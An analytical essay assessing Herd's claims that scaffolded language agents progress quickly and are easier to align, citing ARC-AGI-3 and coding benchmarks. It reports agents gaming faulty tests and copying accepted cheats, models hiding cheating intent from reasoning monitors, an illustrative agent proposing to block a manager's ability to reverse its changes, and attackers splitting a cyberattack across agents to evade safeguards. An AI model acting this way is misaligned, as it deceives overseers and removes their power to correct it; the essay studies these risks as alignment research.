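Two faculties compound if adding both to an agent improves it by more than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. Testing this requires four versions of the agent: one with neither faculty, two with one faculty each, and one with both. *Generative Agents* doesn't provide this comparison, because Park and colleagues removed the parts cumulatively and never tested planning or reflection without memory. Herd's third premise, which is central to the claim that progress would be fast, is still supported mostly by an argument from how human cognition works.

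### Cheap to start, expensive to make reliable

Herd was struck by how quickly the first agents appeared. BabyAGI, a program similar to AutoGPT, took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. HuggingGPT taught a model to call outside software by showing it at most 40 examples. Herd inferred that improvements might come just as easily, and expected an internet full of such agents within a year.

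He was right that many people would try, but he was wrong to judge how much work a dependable agent would take from how much a first version took. A weekend is enough to write a loop that searches the web. Making the loop recover from a badly built web page, a misleading result or a forgotten instruction is a different kind of work, and much of it turned out to depend on the model.

Writing scaffolds now takes even less work than Herd predicted, because models write their own. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, describes how the model played unfamiliar puzzle games in September 2026 when it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, as well as a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. Nobody had to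 design those parts in advance. This supports Herd's view that the software is easy to write, but it also suggests that the limiting factor is having a model good enough to write it.

### When training replaces the scaffold

The most serious objection to Herd's argument is that training can build into a model whatever a scaffold supplies. In 2023, some developers got better answers with self-critique prompts, and others wrote programs that made a model explore several lines of thought and compare them. From late 2024, laboratories used reinforcement learning to train models that do such things in a single chain of thought. The trained behaviour is more flexible than a fixed sequence of prompts because the model can check a doubtful step repeatedly and skip checking an obvious one. Herd himself wrote in February 2026 that reasoning models had largely eclipsed the earlier scaffolds for directing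 thought.

He replies that the faculties matter whether developers implement them in a Python script or in the model's weights. On this view, the success of reasoning models confirms that LLMs needed something like deliberate thought.

The reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument. If training supplies executive function, hobbyists and small companies contribute much less, because few of them can afford to train a leading model. The reply also makes the claim harder to test, because almost any improvement in an LLM can be described as the model gaining some human faculty. Testing the claim therefore requires an independent measure of the faculty, like the one Li and colleagues attempted.

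Models can learn some faculties through training more easily than others. Executive function is mostly a set of skills, which a model can learn from practice on other tasks. Episodic memory consists of facts about what happened to a particular agent, and many of those events happen after training ends. Training can teach a model to take good notes and consult them, but the notes have to be stored outside the weights unless the model keeps learning during use. If the objection is right about executive function, scaffolds should now help mainly by preserving information.

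### The same model in different scaffolds

The cleanest way to measure what a scaffold adds is to keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. Coding is the best-studied case. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Its developers also wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model a command line and little else. With this scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65% of the problems in the standard set in 2025. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported 72.7% with its own setup. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, similarly found in early 2026 that the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over METR's simpler scaffolds on its tasks.

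One exception comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton, which tests agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their published code. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. Yet the older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with the leaderboard's scaffold than with Claude Code. It is therefore hard to say how many points a scaffold is worth, because that depends on how well it fits the model.

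### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a different setup that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material when the context grows too long. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard method for official scores, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons between companies are fair.

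In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard setup lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. The two produced very different scores at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
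| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The provider's setup was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. In games that the model solved with both setups at the same effort level, the provider's setup used about half as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

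The pattern continued with the next model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026. That run used the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The score with the standard setup was 70.3%.

A 30-point gap with the same model is strong evidence that continuity matters. An agent that has worked out how a door opens should not have to work it out again, and short notes apparently leave out a lot of what it learned. The table also suggests that memory can substitute for reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the provider's setup than with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

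It is weaker evidence for Herd's broader claim. Both setups include some memory, and the richer record is closer to working memory than to a lasting store of past episodes. The provider's setup both keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Neither setup adds executive function, since the software doesn't choose goals, criticise plans or prompt the model to stop and reconsider. OpenAI also designed these features for its own models, so the standard setup may partly measure the harm of removing something the model normally has.

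Changing the model had an even larger effect. OpenAI's two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, while the official score rose eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize may have revised the standard setup in between.

The games also leave out much of what executive function is for. ARC Prize notes that, unlike most real work, they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants, with frequent "mission creep". A model with this weakness could still get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because the only goal there is to finish the level.

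### Telling a model how to think

Li and colleagues tested executive function more directly. They found which sequences of reasoning steps correlated with correct answers on each type of problem, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn these into instructions. For a moral dilemma, the instructions are to identify the conflicting positions, then think of possible resolutions, then trace the consequences of each. They put the instructions before each problem and ran 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types.

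Accuracy rose for 11 of the models and fell for four. The five strongest gained 5.3 percentage points on average, from 59.0% to 64.3%, and improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points. The middle five gained about one point. The weakest five lost 3.6 points, and one very small model lost 13.1. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, which fits AutoGPT's history.

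That last figure may be inflated. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded responses against a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. Guided answers may have scored higher partly because they looked more like Claude's. The strongest models also gained 5.9 points on well-structured problems, where this is less of a concern.

Herd discussed an earlier version of this study in February 2026. He argued that metacognition, the skill of monitoring and managing one's own thinking, accounts for much of the remaining difference between LLMs and people. Written text shows the results of thinking far more often than how people managed it, so he expects models to learn this skill late. He pointed to experiments in which simple classifiers could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was likely to be right, which suggests that models have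 information about their own errors but make little use of it. He also cited tests in which reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

Herd was cautious about guidance. He judged that it had backfired almost as often as it had helped, and noted that the researchers had not tried it on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in their study. The revised figures are somewhat more favorable, but they still don't cover any leading model. If the benefit keeps growing with ability, the best models would gain the most, but they may also have learned to do without guidance.

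### Herd's own verdicts

Herd has reviewed his forecast twice. In a later comment on his first post, written after the first reasoning models appeared, he said progress had been a bit slower than he expected. He wrote that chain of thought had worked less well by default than he had assumed, because people seldom write down their step-by-step reasoning, so models had little of it to learn from. Fixing this took specialised training. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until they could see them, because the underlying code is often messy. And the industry had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

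By June 2026 he said more bluntly that his early work on scaffolding had been "largely wrong about speed and ordering", because AutoGPT and similar systems did not quickly become useful. He thought he had been right that developers would concentrate on chain of thought as the next step towards human-like competence. He also thought the other faculties were finally arriving, as coding agents kept notes and lists of subgoals. He still thought it likely (50% to 90%) that the first AI capable of taking over would be an LLM with human-like faculties added by scaffolding and training.

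Herd's more instructive mistake was to expect software to supply deliberate thought to models that lacked it. Laboratories first trained models to deliberate. The notes and task lists that had done little for AutoGPT then became useful, because models could be trusted to act on them.

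## The argument that such systems are easier to align

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Herd's second claim is that both properties will be easier to achieve in language agents than in other kinds of advanced AI, though he has never called this a complete solution. The argument has four premises:

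1. People can give an agent its goals in ordinary language, which the model already understands.
2. The agent plans and reasons in text that people can read.
3. The scaffold can send each plan to a reviewer before the agent carries it out.
4. Developers will want these features anyway, so the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of building a system safely, will be low.

### Goals in ordinary language

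The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a detailed case for language agents in a 2023 essay, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They start from failures of reinforcement learning. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected them for their own sake.

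A user can simply tell a language agent to "put the red bricks on the blue bricks". The model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it, and can infer that spare keys are useless once the chests are open.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much this lowers the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They start with figures from a 2021 analysis by Carlsmith, which apply if people build artificial general intelligence: a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, a 65% chance that some systems then seek power, a 40% chance that this disempowers humanity, and a 95% chance that the result is a catastrophe. Their product is about 10%. If language agents reduce the first and third figures to a tenth of their values and halve the second, the risk falls to 0.05%. If they instead halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls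 to 1.9%.

The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the numbers are mostly illustrative. The three cuts also all depend on the assumption that the goals written in an agent's memory are the ones that drive its behavior, so all three fail if it is false.

There is reason to doubt this argument, because the LLMs in these systems are themselves trained with reward functions. Laboratories train them by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that software grades automatically, and a model can learn to satisfy the grading criteria without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. A model that has learned to do this can understand an instruction correctly and still not follow it.

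Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a related worry, that a future LLM might develop goals of its own. They replied that the LLM would not know it was driving an agent. Its weights would also stay the same during use, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. The first point is out of date, since a coding agent's prompt now lists the tools the model controls. The second has held up better, but a model that has learned to game tests can do so without leaving notes.

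### A second opinion from the same model

In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), Herd proposed that the scaffold check an agent's plans by calling a fresh instance of the LLM that has not seen the reasoning so far. The new instance answers scripted questions, such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect would be. The scaffold then makes further calls to estimate how likely that side effect is and averages the results. If the danger is too great, the scaffold requests a new plan or consults a person. Herd compares this to bringing a newcomer into a committee to check each proposal. A long discussion can lead a model to a bad idea, and a fresh instance has not been influenced by that discussion.

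Herd's later essay, *System 2 alignment*, extends the review to new subgoals and beliefs. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its file-storage bill by 30% this month and to let the finance manager reverse any change.

1. The agent proposes deleting duplicate files. The reviewer approves, and the agent goes ahead.
2. The manager restores some of the files, and the savings stall at 18%.
3. After many steps of reasoning about the shortfall, the agent proposes a new subgoal, which is to block the manager from restoring files until the month ends.
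4. The scaffold holds this back. It gives a fresh instance the original instructions, the subgoal and the exact command, and the instance reports that the manager would lose a power the instructions protect.
5. Three more calls put the chance of that outcome at 90%, 95% and 100%. The average of 95% is far above the company's limit.
6. The scaffold rejects the subgoal. The agent then suggests sending the manager a list of files to approve.

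The agent drifted because it kept the 30% target but lost the condition attached to it. The reviewer had both, but it also needed to see the exact command. If it had seen only a description such as "tidy up account permissions", it might have approved the command.

Herd suggests partly addressing the problem of a model checking its own work by using different models as reviewers and questioning them from several angles. He points to Tree of Thoughts, a program that raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74% by making it explore and compare several lines of reasoning. However, a planner can use the same technique.

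One reader of the proposal objected that developers would have an obvious reason to keep training such agents by reinforcement learning. If the reviewer's verdicts then influenced the training, an agent could learn to get plans past the reviewer instead of making better plans. Herd answered that the review governs only decisions, and that language agents were not being trained continuously. Herd's second point was true of AutoGPT, but it offers less protection as agents begin to learn while in use.

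### Whether the transcript can be trusted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can also arise when training penalises only a model's final actions, and that it carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

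Written reasoning can mislead without any concealment. In some experiments, models gave the same final answer after researchers altered the reasoning steps, which suggests that the steps had not determined the answer. Other researchers slanted a prompt by adding a remark such as "I think the answer is (B)". The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents would not receive slanted prompts and that GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried it. The first reply is weak because an agent that reads web pages and other people's files will often encounter slanted text.

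Herd's better reply is that a reviewer can judge the proposed action regardless of the reasoning given for it. Blocking the manager's access, for example, is a bad idea however the system explains it. He admits that this is also dangerous, because if reviews seem to work while the reasoning is unfaithful, it will be hard to tell whether they really do.

Such an agent would also produce too much text for people to read. Herd guessed that an agent near human ability would make hundreds to millions of LLM calls while developing a useful plan. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 167 days to read 100,000 calls of 200 words each. Other AI systems would therefore have to do most of the reading and flag what looks alarming. Herd worries that people would do this oversight carelessly and that it could create as much false confidence as real safety.

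A transcript is still worth having, because reasoning that describes a plan to deceive the user is a strong warning. Innocent-looking reasoning, however, is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

### When memory changes what a goal means

Even an agent that sincerely follows its instructions may later interpret them differently. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd argues that useful agents will need to learn on the job, as employees do, and that some of what they learn will change what their goals mean to them. For example, an agent might have the goal of being helpful and harmless to people. If it concludes that some AI systems are people and stores that belief, the goal will cover those systems too, even though its wording hasn't changed. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes a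 worse possibility, in which updates to long-term memory turn an AI that at first schemes rarely or never into one that schemes consistently.

The obvious remedy is to review each belief before the agent stores it. Review would probably catch a sudden redefinition of "people", but it would be less likely to catch a hundred small lessons that each look sensible. Herd concedes that learning that shifts an agent's goals is hard to separate from learning that makes it useful. He suggested testing the problem in simple text-based worlds, where the agents would not need to be competent. In June 2026 he returned to the subject in a co-written series on continual learning, or learning that continues after a system is released.

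Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the safest way to improve language agents was to give them longer memories and better tools while leaving the LLM mostly unchanged. But if Herd is right, longer memories carry risks too.

### One accepted cheat

Herd holds that alignment is a property of the whole agent, and that the model's own alignment is only one important part of it. Vaid's experiments are a good test of this because they changed an agent's surroundings without changing the model's weights.

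Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer. In the team versions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so cheating code was accepted and honest work was rejected.

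When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. When Vaid told agents working alone, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example of cheating.

These results count against the first premise of the argument, because the agents broke a rule written in plain English. They also support Herd's view that the surroundings matter. The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, whereas a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another.

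In an experiment directly relevant to internal review, Vaid had a fresh instance of the workers' own model review each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which strongly supports Herd's proposal, at least where the misconduct is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them cheated as well. A scaffold that rejects a bad plan but leaves it in the prompt while asking for a better one might have the same problem. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would help.

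Other changes to the agents' surroundings reduced cheating by varying amounts. When the record also showed that auditors had overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%. When the cheat carried no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

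Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round, but about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents probably both took acceptance as permission and learned a method that worked, since many copied cheats labeled "rejected", but it is unclear how much each contributed.

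### Splitting the agent up

The researcher Eric Drexler would avoid much of this by not building a single lasting agent. In his open agency model, separate AI systems propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and check the results, while people make the choices. Each system does a short task and by default remembers nothing afterwards. Drexler wants people to be able to audit any lasting store of knowledge that a task needs. The models then need to behave well only most of the time and in narrow roles, because no single output has much effect.

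Vaid's results give this some support. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% for agents with no such history. But switching agents loses continuity, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, and a memory detailed enough to preserve everything useful will probably preserve bad lessons too.

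Splitting up a task can also hide its purpose. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that divided a cyberattack among several AI agents to get around their safeguards. He concludes that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. This is also a problem for Herd's suggestion to give each LLM call a smaller piece of the work so that less reasoning could go wrong. A call given less of the task has fewer chances to scheme, but it is also less able to recognise that it is helping with something harmful.

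### Who pays for the safeguards

Herd's fourth premise has the best support from what developers have done so far. In December 2024, OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, which adapts the training method behind its reasoning models so that a model considers written safety rules before it answers. In one example, a user hid a forbidden request in a cipher, and the model noticed while decoding it that the rules forbade an answer. Herd doesn't count this as alignment in the full sense, because it shapes how a model responds to requests and not the goals of a strongly goal-directed agent. But it shows that a method for improving reasoning can also train a model to apply safety rules, with little extra effort. Herd also sees the automatic approval modes of coding agents as a minimal form of internal review.

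The premise is strongest for checks that users would want anyway, such as whether a plan will work or waste money, and weaker for checks against rare disasters. Suppose an agent proposes one seriously harmful plan in 100,000, and the reviewer wrongly blocks one good plan in 1,000. Users will see about 100 mistaken vetoes for every harmful plan the reviewer stops, and many will want to turn it off. Herd expects this kind of pressure, and also notes that better-behaved models reduce the everyday need for other safeguards, and so the incentive to include them.

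### From ethical goals to following instructions

In 2023 Herd hoped to put ethical goals directly into an agent's prompt, an idea he credited to Shapiro. But *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* rejects "reducing suffering" as a top-level goal, which Herd feared could lead to a world without humans. By July he considered corrigibility the most important goal to include.

Herd later settled on following instructions as the main target. The agent would do what an authorised user means, and check first before doing anything the user might seriously regret. Developers then don't have to write down a complete ethics that a powerful system can't misread, and people can still correct mistakes. It is also close to what developers already train models to do. In a later comment on his 2023 post, Herd called this the biggest advantage of language agents, a change of emphasis from his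 early enthusiasm for agents that think in English.

An agent that follows instructions will also follow a tyrant's instructions. Herd acknowledges that this could let selfish people seize control, and by June 2026 the risk had led him to place some of his hopes back in AI with good values of its own. He still assumes in his work that developers will aim for instruction-following.

Herd now thinks people can probably build and align language agents up to about human levels of competence and autonomy, after which "it gets really dicey". An agent at that level could help with the next stage of alignment research if people instructed it to, but a more capable one might get around the reviews that contained earlier agents. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at roughly 50% and says he would halt development of such systems if the decision were his.
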